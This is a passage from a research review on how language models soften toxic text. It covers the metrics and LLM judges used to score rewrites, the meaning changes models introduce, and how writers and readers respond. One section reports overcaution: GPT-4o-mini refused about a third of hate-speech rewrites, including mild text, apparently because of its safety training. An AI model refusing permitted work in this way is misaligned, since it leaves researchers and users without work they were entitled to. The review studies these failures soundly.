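| BERTScore | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
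| Prompted Llama | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | not tested | not tested | 0.46 | 0.46 |

No metric does well everywhere. GPT-4 was clearly better than the similarity metrics in English, but BERTScore, BLEURT and cosine similarity all beat it in Hindi. The Llama judge did worse than cosine similarity in both languages, so Pauli and colleagues' result doesn't show that every prompted model is good enough. One unusual metric counts the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into the other's. It narrowly beat GPT-4 in English, with a correlation of 0.48. When Mukherjee and colleagues correlated the rankings of the rewrites instead of the raw scores, its correlation fell to 0.21 and GPT-4's to 0.31.

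GPT-4's advantage over the established metrics was larger for overall quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with people's overall ratings of the English rewrites. A combination of the best established metrics for style, content and fluency had a correlation of −0.04, which makes it useless for choosing between rewrites.

Protasov and colleagues' results for content are less favourable to LLM judges. They used human ratings of entries from an earlier detoxification competition, with 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages. In six of the languages, including Arabic, Chinese and German but not English, the weighted cosine similarity agreed with the human ratings better than any of the six models they prompted as judges. They suggest that comparing meanings is a clear matching problem, which suits embeddings.

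That explanation fits poorly with the evidence on reversed facts. A likelier one is that these were ordinary outputs, on which similarity metrics tend to look good. The prompt may also have hurt the judges' performance. It asked only for a yes or no on whether two texts meant the same, and didn't mention that one was supposed to be less toxic. It included an example in which one text called a political party "a gang of idiots" and the other said that they don't know their stuff, and it gave "no" as the correct answer. That answer is defensible, but many people would accept the second text as a good detoxification of the first.

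The human ratings are another possible cause. Protasov and colleagues expected that comparing rewrites with human versions would help, but in five languages their best embedding score simply measured the similarity between the original and the rewrite. They suspect that the raters favoured rewrites that stayed close to the source. If so, a metric that rewards copying would match the ratings because both have the same flaw.

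Training a judge on human ratings worked better than prompting alone. Protasov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings of 14 systems and tested it on six others. For content, it was at or near the top in seven of the nine languages. TextDetox adopted trained Llama judges for content and toxicity in 2025. If the raters favored close copies, a judge trained on their ratings will also score close copies higher.

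### What LLM judges overlook

*AMEND* (2026) lists three known biases of LLM judges. They may favour a text because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. The paper's system tries to limit these biases by giving each judge only one quality to assess and hiding which component wrote the text.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the results. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that rewording the prompt almost always made a judge less consistent than repeating the same prompt. Pauli and colleagues tried four prompts with their Llama judge. On their own test set the correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.83, but on a dataset of restaurant and business reviews it ranged from 0.17 to 0.36.

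A more serious problem for softened text is that judges may overlook a changed claim when the rest of the text has also changed. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one small edit to each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "often" to "always". Four models judged whether the edited passage kept the original meaning. They then judged a version in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything except the edited sentence. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change. For the last column, the prompt also contained a short checklist covering negation, certainty, frequency and cause.

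| Judge | Edit alone | Edit with rewording | Edit with rewording, checklist in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Rewording therefore makes similarity scores too low for faithful rewrites and LLM judges too lenient with unfaithful ones. The judges sometimes reported a change in meaning but treated it as unimportant. DeepSeek approved one passage while describing a "minor" shift from "often" to "always", but rejected it when the prompt included the checklist.

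The checklist takes little effort to use and the improvement is large, but Kaliutau did not test it on faithful rewrites of whole passages, so it may also make judges reject good rewrites. Detoxification would also need different rules, because Kaliutau's checklist treats any dropped claim as a failure, and a strict judge could fail a rewrite of the deposit complaint for removing "idiot". A better version would let the model remove insults but not change who did what, how often, or how certain the claim is.

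### Mistaking "you" for an insult

LLM judges also misjudge toxicity, which can distort the joint score even when the similarity score is right. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) reported that language models often treat addressing someone directly as a sign of toxicity. The study used 1.25 million news comments that several people had rated. Among the comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

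All seven language models in the study had this bias to some extent. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

Comments that say "you" might also be ruder in ways the raters missed, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down in a discussion, this reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the word itself caused some of the false alarms. Showing the model the comment each reply answered did not solve the problem.

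This bias is likely to affect softened replies, because people who argue online usually address each other as "you". A good rewrite of "You never answered my email, you idiot" is "You never answered my email," but a biased judge might still call it toxic. "My email never received an answer" would be less likely to be called toxic, but it no longer accuses anyone. A developer who chose between rewrites by their toxicity scores could end up with a system that removes accusations along with insults. Protasov and colleagues asked their judges whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic. This should reduce the bias when both texts contain "you", but it would still favor a rewrite that left the word out.

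## What changes in meaning when models soften text

Similarity scores and LLM judges can both miss a changed claim, so some of the best evidence about softened text comes from people who read the rewrites and noted the errors. Laugier and colleagues did this in 2021 for a system they had trained on unpaired comments. That system is long out of date, but newer models still make similar mistakes.

### Additions, inventions and reversals

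Sometimes the system finished a rewrite and then added related material that nobody had asked for, which Laugier and colleagues call supererogation. One comment told somebody to stop being lazy and read a bit about the subject. The rewrite told them to be better informed "before you try to make a comment", a dig that the original didn't contain.

A hallucination is fluent text that has little to do with the original. For example, a comment that used a swear word to say that half of all teachers don't care became a claim that half of them have no PhD. A position reversal replaces the writer's opinion with a different one. In one case, "This is absolutely the most idiotic post i have ever read" became praise for "the most important thing i have read on this thread".

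Another of their examples is harder to classify. The system changed "dubya was a moron", about George W. Bush, to "dubya was a republican". The new sentence is polite, true and only one word different, but it replaces the writer's opinion of Bush with a fact about his party. This is probably best described as a very small hallucination. Readers who saw only the rewrite would have no reason to suspect a change, though they would be puzzled by a similar rewrite that turned Trump and Clinton, whom the writer had called morons, into supporters of each other.

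Laugier and colleagues read the rewrites of 100 randomly chosen comments and found supererogation in about 17% and hallucination in about 34%, though a hallucination often affected only part of the sentence. Longer comments led to more hallucinations. They did not report the number of reversals, which would be useful to know because a reversal makes the writer appear to hold a view they reject. Crowd workers gave the system an average of 2.63 out of 5 for preserving content, the highest score of the five systems they rated.

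The reversals may have come from the training data. Toxic comments tend to be negative, so a system trained to make them civil may also learn to turn criticism into support. Laugier and colleagues point out that a person would instead rephrase an attack as polite disagreement. They didn't test the training-data explanation, and it can't be the only one, because prompted GPT-3.5 also reversed a post's stance.

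### Refusals and machine-written examples

A prompted model can also refuse to rewrite a post. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 posts that people had labelled as hate speech in four existing datasets. The model refused 4,103 of them, about a third. A longer prompt that described the task as promoting respectful communication and told the model not to comment on the text got it to rewrite only 474 of the refused posts.

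Refusing is arguably the right response to a post that has no clean version, and the ParaDetox workers could also refuse. But the model refuses milder text too. In an early trial on 20 ordinary toxic sentences from ParaDetox, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 80% and the larger GPT-4o rewrote 70%. So some refusals probably reflect the model's safety training more than the lack of a faithful rewrite. The team dropped the refused posts without sorting them, so nobody knows how many could have been rewritten well enough to use. A platform would have to delete such posts, show them unchanged or send them to a person.

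The longer prompt may also have made the rewrites less faithful. It required "clear, empathetic, and inclusive speech" that preserved the speaker's core intent, which is impossible when that intent is to demean a group.

The remaining 8,276 posts and their rewrites form the ParaDeHate dataset. In the team's procedure, GPT-4o-mini also checks whether each rewrite keeps the meaning and whether it is still toxic, and the team discards any that fail. But the model didn't refuse exactly 8,276 posts, so either every rewrite passed both checks or the team didn't use the checks to filter this dataset.

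The published examples make a perfect pass rate hard to believe. One post recalled that Donald Trump had said the congresswoman Maxine Waters had a low IQ, and added that Trump "forgot to add" a string of racist and sexist insults. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors." The insults were the writer's own, but the rewrite reads like a news report. Most people would welcome the removal of the insults, but the rewrite also removes the writer's stance and keeps the remark about Waters's IQ.

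Another post wasn't hateful. Its writer joked about hating people who always agree with them, and asked "can u fight me or something". In the rewrite, the writer says "I find it frustrating when people always agree with me" and wishes they would share their own opinions. This keeps the complaint but loses the joke and makes the tone more formal.

In one example, a golf fan wanted somebody to choke a spectator who kept yelling "mashed potatoes", and referred to the spectator with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. The rewrite asks somebody to stop the person and ends with "What an annoyance!" It works well because it removes the slur and the violence but leaves the fan just as fed up.

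Before building ParaDeHate, the team tested whether a model could replace the crowd workers who wrote ParaDetox. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the toxic sentences from that dataset, then trained one copy of BART, a fairly small language model, on the machine rewrites and another on the human ones.

| Measure | Trained on human rewrites | Trained on machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs classified as non-toxic | 0.96 | 0.98 |
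| Similarity to the original | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Share of outputs classified as fluent | 0.71 | 0.91 |

*LLM in the Loop* calls the two versions comparable, but a drop from 0.85 to 0.70 seems too large for that, given that the higher-scoring version already removed nearly all the toxicity. Some of the drop may be harmless, because GPT-4o-mini probably reworded more freely than the crowd workers. The fluency gain may have the same cause, since a model that rewords a badly typed post will also tidy it up. Still, a model trained on free rewrites learns to rewrite freely, and each extra change could alter a claim.

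The team also compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether rewrites kept their meaning with a simple rule that accepted any rewrite with a similarity above 0.70. The two agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For toxicity, GPT-4o-mini and a classifier agreed better, with a kappa of 0.72. The paper gives no human ratings of meaning that could show whether GPT-4o-mini or the rule was right more often.

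Toxicity scores for the hateful posts are hard to interpret too. The classifier rated 31% of the original posts non-toxic, so a program that changed nothing would score 31%. One that only deleted words on a list would score 65%. Machine-written data is still likely to remain popular because it is cheap. ParaDeHate cost $3.39 in OpenAI fees, less than 1% of what ParaDetox cost.

### Anger turned into politeness

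Over-softening means turning a critical or angry text into a polite or cheerful one, so that it loses its stance or emotional force. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) gives the example of a customer who complains about a slow delivery with words like "trash" and "idiot". A model rewrites the message so politely that the person handling the complaint misunderstands it. A rewrite that removed the insults but still sounded angry would have served the customer better.

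This example comes from the work on ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset built to test whether models can write such a version. The researchers first removed hate speech and tried to keep only mildly toxic sentences and dialogues. Alibaba's Qwen-Max model then drafted a rewrite of each of the 5,132 remaining texts, with instructions to replace only the toxic wording and keep the emotional tone.

Three native speakers reviewed the results. Although the team had already excluded hate speech, the reviewers discarded more than half of the texts as unsuitable for rewriting, 2,856 because they were too toxic and 709 because they were not toxic. Of the 1,567 texts they kept, they accepted the model's draft for 482 and edited it for 1,085 (69%). A final check removed 11 more, leaving 1,556. The most common toxic word in these texts is "disgusting", which people mostly use to express dissatisfaction.

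The team then prompted 17 models to rewrite these texts and trained a classifier to sort the results into toxic, neutral and polite. "Neutral" here means that the rewrite keeps the writer's feeling without the abuse. The table shows seven of the models. The last column gives the cosine similarity to the original, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Polite | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
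| GPT-4o | 18% | 67% | 15% | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 64% | 15% | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 92.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 7% | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 59% | 5% | 95.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 43% | 22% | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 49% | 11% | 95.3 |

GPT-4o did best, but a third of its rewrites were still either toxic or too polite. Gemini 2.5 Flash was rarely too polite, mainly because it left so many texts toxic. Among the commercial models, this looks like a trade-off between missing abuse and overcorrecting it. The trade-off isn't strict, since DeepSeek-R1 left as many texts toxic as DeepSeek-V3 and made more texts too polite, and the small Llama model did badly on both counts. All the models are at least a year old, and newer ones may keep the tone better.

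The similarity scores hardly reflected these changes. DeepSeek-R1 produced polite rewrites four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its similarity score was only about three points lower. All 17 models scored between 92.5 and 95.6. One reason is that a complaint about a delivery is still about that delivery when it is reworded politely. Another is that dialogues make up about 40% of the dataset, and models left most of their text unchanged. Most models scored 98 or 99 on the short dialogues.

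The three models with the highest similarity scores each left 36% to 40% of the texts toxic, so a developer who picked a model by similarity alone would get one that often leaves the insults in.

The shares in the table depend on the classifier, which may have mistaken some plain anger for toxicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 98% of the words that the annotators had marked as toxic, but the classifier still labelled 31% of its rewrites toxic. The team suggests that models like this one keep the emotion so intense that the result still seems toxic. If the classifier was wrong about many of those rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done better than GPT-4o. The team trained the classifier on the same dataset used to test the models, which probably favours rewrites that resemble the annotators' own. They give no accuracy figure for the classifier. Differences of a few points therefore mean little,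 though the difference between 5% and 21% polite is harder to explain by classifier error.

Models did much better on plain sentences than on disguised insults or long conversations. GPT-4o left 6% of single sentences toxic, compared with 41% of sentences that used emoji as insults, 41% of those that replaced an offensive word with one that sounds the same, and 59% of the longest dialogues. The last three percentages are rough because they come from only about 50, 40 and 35 texts, respectively. Only 3% of GPT-4o's rewrites of the longest dialogues were too polite, which suggests that it was missing the abuse rather than softening it too much.

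The team also had annotators compare neutral and polite rewrites of 100 of the texts, and the annotators chose the neutral version 79 times. However, the question was which version better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity, and the neutral versions were neutral because they had kept the writer's feeling. The result confirms that people notice when a rewrite loses the anger, but it doesn't show which version they would rather see in their own feed.

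### Comparing systems with human rewrites

Human rewrites better show how much change is necessary. For the 2025 TextDetox competition, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) added Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Japanese and Tatar, bringing the total to 15 languages. The task covered only openly offensive wording in sentences that also had some neutral content, so the systems had a reasonable chance of finding a clean version.

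After the competition, the organisers rescored the human rewrites and the entries with a trained LLM judge. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, a paper by two of the entrants, reports the results. In the nine languages where the organisers had supplied human-written training pairs, human rewrites averaged 0.820 on the joint score for style, content and fluency, and the best team averaged 0.812. In the six new languages, the averages were 0.828 for human rewrites and 0.722 for the best team. The table compares the human rewrites with GemDetox in some of these languages.

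| Language | Human rewrites | GemDetox |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.846 | 0.871 |
| Chinese | 0.716 | 0.796 |
| French | 0.724 | 0.889 |
| German | 0.930 | 0.919 |
| Amharic | 0.742 | 0.614 |
| Hebrew | 0.783 | 0.681 |
| Tatar | 0.780 | 0.495 |
| Hinglish | 0.887 | 0.592 |

By this measure, the system beat people in English, Chinese and French. That may be partly true, since some human rewrites are poor, but smoother sentences could also explain some of the advantage. According to the paper, GemDetox also generated three candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored best against a human rewrite, which a website would not have. In Tatar and Hinglish, the systems were clearly worse than people, and the gap is too large for such details to explain.

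The two entrants also read 150 of their system's rewrites in each language. The Hebrew test sentences mix insults with political disapproval and partisan hatred. The system sometimes removed political criticism as though it were toxic and sometimes left hostility in place, but the entrants don't say how often. A constructed English example of the first error would be changing "This useless minister has wrecked the health service" to "The health service is facing difficulties." The rewrite is civil but no longer blames the minister. Even if such errors are rare, they are serious, because people who criticise a government usually want readers to know whom they blame. The paper also warns that minorities often rely on social media to voice dissent and may experience this kind of rewriting as censorship.

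The paper's examples contain other changes in meaning, not all of which it discusses. An Italian writer swore at everyone on a forum, and the system changed this to "I'm angry with all of you". The rewrite correctly identifies the feeling as anger but reports it instead of expressing it. The same rewrite replaced a vulgar insult with "idiots", so it was still rude.

In a Spanish example, somebody used a vulgar phrase to complain that their dog was useless and had run off with a soft toy just when they had got up to play. The Spanish word for a female dog is also an insult for a woman. The system changed the word to "girlfriend" but kept the vulgar phrase, so a harmless complaint about a pet became an insult to a partner. The paper lists this only as missed profanity, but replacing the dog with a girlfriend is surely the bigger problem. In Amharic, about 30% of the rewrites the entrants read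 were ungrammatical or had no clear meaning.

More recent models also change text more than people do, at least in Tatar. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives scores for 600 sentences from the competition. The human rewrites averaged 0.94 for similarity to the originals and counted as completely non-toxic. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 for similarity and a GPT-5 model 0.73, and both left some toxicity. Deleting every word on a list of toxic terms gave a similarity of 0.90 but left more toxicity than either model.

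This comparison somewhat favours the human annotators, because their guidelines asked for as few changes as possible, which leads to high similarity scores. Models also have relatively little training text in Tatar, so the gap is probably smaller in English. But the human rewrites show that the abuse could be removed from these sentences while staying closer to the original, so much of the models' extra change was unnecessary.

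### Essays and stories with nothing to soften

If models change abusive text more than they need to, they may do the same to text that contains no abuse. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* with 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their first draft after getting feedback from an expert.

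The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They used five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings only slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded the essays, but they were also large when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct the grammar. With the minimal-edit instruction, the models' versions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. The students were free to rewrite whatever they liked, so the comparison, if anything,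 understates how much more the models changed the essays.

Some of these shifts may only reflect new wording, so individual edits are stronger evidence that the meaning changed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America wasn't ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit deletes "perhaps" and reverses the student's comparison, so the argument no longer supports the conclusion. The expert's feedback may have led the models to change the content, but it can't be the main cause, because emotional wording changed more without the feedback.

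Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with 100 people in the United States, who each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they wished. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 relied on it heavily. An LLM judge then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them. Light users' essays closely resembled those of people who wrote without a model.

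This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial usually provides, because the trial assigned access to the model at random but let participants decide how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let a model write the essay, in which case their essays might have been neutral even without it. The trial also concerns text that a model largely composed, so it is less informative about what happens when a model rewords an opinion that a writer has already stated.

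Personal stories are closer to that situation. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 of them, averaging 244 words, with each of three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the models to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another asked only for a rewrite, and the third asked for an improvement that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone.

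When asked only to improve the story, all three models changed the style in the same direction on all 13 features that van Nuenen measured. Contractions fell by 31% on average and first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" by 9%, while vocabulary became more varied and commas more frequent. Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made almost no difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. It roughly halved the increase in emotional words and longer words, but did little to stop the loss of first-person pronouns.

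The rewrites also changed how people told their stories. Narrators spent less time describing events as they happened and more time looking back on them, with phrases such as "I now realize". They used fewer words like "because" and more abstract nouns like "situation". When asked to preserve the author's voice, the models kept nearly as much description of events as the originals, but the narrators still looked back more and gave fewer explicit reasons.

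The two studies used the same small embedding model, MiniLM, but reached opposite conclusions about meaning. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between the stories and their rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concluded that the models had mostly changed the form and not the content. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded from the shifts in the essays they studied that the models had changed the meaning.

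Both sets of measurements can be correct. A rewrite can be much closer to its original than to an unrelated text and still be further from it than a careful human editor's version would be. Neither comparison can show whether a particular claim was preserved, and the essay on self-driving cars would probably have had a high similarity score too. Van Nuenen's other results also make it hard to separate form from content cleanly, since removing a "because" can remove the writer's reason.

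### From ordinary text to abusive posts

Instructions in a prompt don't reliably limit what a model changes in ordinary text, and the same is probably true of toxic posts. If a model told to correct grammar can reverse an argument, "keep the meaning" is weak protection in a prompt that also asks for a new tone. The instruction is still worth including, since asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes.

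Models also make the language more impersonal. Many angry posts are about what one person did to another, so the pronouns matter. For example, a model with the habits that these studies found might rewrite the invented complaint "I rang you three times and you never called me back, you clowns" as "Several calls have gone unanswered." The new version isn't false and has no insult, but it omits who called and who failed to reply. Losing the word "because" would also hurt a complaint more than a story, since the reason is often the main thing the reader needs to know.

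The size of the changes is less likely to carry over. A model has less room to add adjectives and rearrange arguments in a post of a dozen words than in an essay. But a short post may contain only one claim, so a single bad edit can remove everything the writer had to say. Softening a toxic post also requires some change, whereas almost any change of content in a grammar correction is a mistake. A large shift in a toxic post may therefore just mean that the model removed an insult that made up much of the post.

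Edits to ordinary text are least useful as a guide to how softening changes emotion. When the models made general improvements to the student essays, they used 37% to 54% more positive words, but also 24% to 38% more negative ones. A model told to soften a post should use fewer negative words. The Chinese results are more useful here because those models had to remove abuse while keeping the anger. The best of them did this only about two-thirds of the time.

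## How writers and readers respond to softened text

A person who wrote an angry post can usually tell whether a rewrite still expresses what they meant, while similarity metrics and LLM judges are often wrong about this. Researchers can learn a lot by offering writers rewrites and recording which ones they accept. The evidence about readers is weaker. Writers' choices don't show whether softening helps readers, because a writer might accept a polite version that hurts its target as much as the original, or refuse one that would have hurt the target less.

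### Rephrasing an argument about guns

In October 2022, 1,574 people in the United States chatted online about gun laws, each with someone who disagreed with them. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) randomly chose some of the pairs and gave one person in each an assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT.

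The assistant stepped in at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that. Each time, it held the message back and offered three alternatives in random order. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or send the original. The assistant made these offers regardless of tone, so it often offered to soften messages that weren't rude.

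Writers accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of replaced messages as 899, exactly half of 1,798. The totals may count each message twice, which would not change the two-thirds rate.

The writers' partners benefited most. Compared with people in chats without an assistant, partners of someone who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents in general, and about 6 points more willing in chats long enough for four suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in chats of that length, so the larger figure depends on the assumption that the suggestions did not influence who stayed. Writers who used the assistant did not rate their conversations higher, but their respect for opponents rose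 by nearly as much as their partners' did.

Neither the writers nor their partners changed their views on gun policy more than people in the ordinary chats. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, since it suggests that a model can improve a conversation without pushing anyone towards a position. However, the researchers found no remaining benefit when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

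Stable policy views don't show that the rewrites kept the writers' meaning. To check the content, Argyle and colleagues grouped the messages by topic and found the same mix before and after rephrasing, but a rewrite could reverse a message's position without changing its topic, as with "ban these guns" and "don't ban these guns." The writers' choices are better evidence, because they saw every version and would probably have refused one that reversed their position. They did accept weaker statements, since the rephrasings they chose contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals.

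Some of the suggestions also added considerate remarks that the writer had not thought to make, such as the paper's example of an acknowledgement, "I can see you care a lot about this issue". If such remarks made the partner feel more respected, part of the improvement came from new content rather than gentler wording.

The political chats were also between people recruited through a survey firm, and the suggestions were designed for policy disagreements. Someone who wants to tell immigrants that they are filthy has less reason to accept a sentence that acknowledges the other side. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be used to predict how often people who write hate speech would accept a rewrite.

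### Rewrites that writers reject

In *DeMod*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, try a ChatGPT-based tool for making posts less toxic. The tool highlights toxic words in a draft, explains what is wrong with them, simulates how a friend or a stranger might react, and suggests a rewrite.

The tool also tries to imitate the user's style. It takes harmless posts from the user's history and swaps in toxic words to create abusive versions. It then puts each pair into the model's prompt, with the abusive version first and the original second.

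Thirty-five people used the tool for a week, and seven said they were unwilling to accept the modified posts. Some of the others may have been neutral rather than willing, since the questionnaire also had a neutral answer. More than 65% of the users gave the rewrites a good score for keeping the original meaning. The group was probably sympathetic, because up to 28 of the 35 had already taken part in interviews about what such a tool should do.

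Some users complained about over-softening, which also appears in datasets. One wrote that the tool often altered the original intent completely, "changing a critical attitude to a neutral or even positive one". The paper's own demonstration has a milder form of the problem. In the draft, the writer says that some celebrities' fans bully female artists and calls those fans repulsive. In the rewrite, the fans are "troubling" and their attitude towards female artists is "perplexing". The rewrite is clearly less toxic, as Li and colleagues say, but it also removes the accusation of bullying, which was the writer's main factual claim.

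A rewrite that keeps a writer's claims may still not satisfy the writer. In the earlier interviews, one person said that a revision that was too formal had no place on their social media. Willingness to accept the rewrites was associated with how well they matched the user's style (p = 0.044), while the association with preserved meaning was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). With only 35 people, the difference between those two results means little. Still, many people may not want to post text in the formal style under their own names, even though that style looks the safest for preserving claims.

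### Asking writers to revise their own words

A tool can also leave the rewriting to the writer. This keeps a model from adding to or reversing the meaning, but it works only if people revise. *Key to Kindness* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) tested a phone keyboard that warned people when a draft seemed toxic and asked them to reconsider it, without suggesting new words.

The 575 participants, all in the UK, replied to provocative messages in mock versions of Twitter and WhatsApp. Perspective API scored their drafts, and a score above 60% triggered a warning. Some people saw it while typing and others after they pressed "send". For some, the warning also disabled the keyboard or the send button for 30 seconds.

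Most participants never triggered a warning. Of the 203 messages that triggered one, 125 (62%) were below the threshold for a warning by the time the writer sent them. In a control group that saw no warnings, flagged messages did not become significantly less toxic, although there were only 22 of them.

The least effective design was a warning after "send" with no delay. These messages ended up about 0.15 more toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, than messages whose writers saw a simple banner while typing. Adding the 30-second delay closed most of the gap, but people found delays annoying, so a banner during typing looks like the best choice. Warner and colleagues' explanation for this is confusing. They report that people revised more often when the warning came after "send", but in interviews people said it was easier to change a message they hadn't finished.

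Some people type out an angry message to relieve their feelings and then delete it. A warning that appears while they are typing interrupts this. It also made some participants worry that the system was recording words they never meant to send.

The toxicity results have a common weakness, because Perspective API both triggered the warnings and measured the improvement. A writer could lower the toxicity score by replacing one rude word while keeping the attack. One participant objected that people who had abused him escaped moderation because "they didn't use naughty words".

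Warnings also seem to work outside the laboratory, though less often. Warner and colleagues cite an evaluation of a similar prompt on Twitter, in which users deleted 9% of the offensive tweets, revised 22%, and posted the rest unchanged.

When people do revise their comments, they may make them more positive, as models do. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), 67 people wrote comments about abortion, rated the emotions in their own and other people's comments, and then revised their own. The revisions used more balanced and positive language, which isn't surprising because the instructions asked for a version suitable for a social discussion. Still, the result suggests that some of the positivity models add in rewrites resembles what people add when they try to be polite.

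Apart from the Twitter evaluation, these studies relied on people who had agreed to take part, and people who regularly post abuse may be harder to influence. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 893 people in seven large Reddit communities. The researchers invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot about it, and found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month. A suggestion at the moment of posting might work better than a conversation about past posts, but a voluntary tool can only soften the posts of people who choose to use it.

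### Reading hate with the worst words replaced

No experiment seems to have compared how readers react to hostile posts and to formal, casual, inspirational and humorous versions of them. Hasan and colleagues tested those styles with an emotion classifier rather than with readers. The closest experiment tested softened hate speech on people acting as content moderators.

For *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 80 people to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional website. GPT-4o replaced the offensive expressions with euphemisms and left the rest of each comment unchanged. In one comment, "downfall" became "embarrassing moment". The two lead researchers then picked the versions that best preserved the meaning, so these rewrites were probably more faithful than those a live system would produce.

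Four groups of 20 people each read a different version of the comments. The first group read the originals. The second read comments with a grey box hiding the group under attack, and the third read the softened wording. The fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words. Before and after the task, everyone rated their positive and negative feelings, which gave a score from −24 (entirely negative) to 24 (entirely positive).

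| What the group read | Average mood before | Average mood after |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.00 | 1.95 |
| Comments with the target hidden | 10.65 | 2.70 |
| Comments with softened wording | 10.35 | 0.20 |
| Both changes, with originals on request | 10.35 | −0.30 |

Moderating hate speech made people feel much worse. Their average mood fell by about ten points, with no measurable difference between those who read the original wording and those who read the softened wording. Softening the comments didn't make people less tired either. However, the groups with modified comments rated the hate as less severe, and in interviews people described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the worst.

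A lower severity rating is therefore weak evidence that softening protects readers. Softer wording did not lead participants to overlook hate that was still there, which would have made lower ratings a bad sign. All four groups made the right decision on 75% to 80% of the comments, and the two groups that read softened wording caught slightly more of the hateful ones. But participants were looking for hate speech, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't doing.

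With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in mood. The participants also knew that the system had softened the comments, so they may have imagined the originals. Park and colleagues did not choose participants for belonging to the groups that the comments attacked. An immigrant who reads that landlords should avoid immigrants might benefit more than a bystander from the removal of "filthy", or might find the advice just as hurtful without it.

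### Hidden hostility

Readers use a writer's tone to decide whether to reply, block the person or ask for help. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, studied how much of this information remains after a model polishes a message. They asked four open models, as an ordinary user might, to polish each message before sending and keep its meaning. Trained language models, rather than human readers, estimated how toxic, rude or distressed each writer was.

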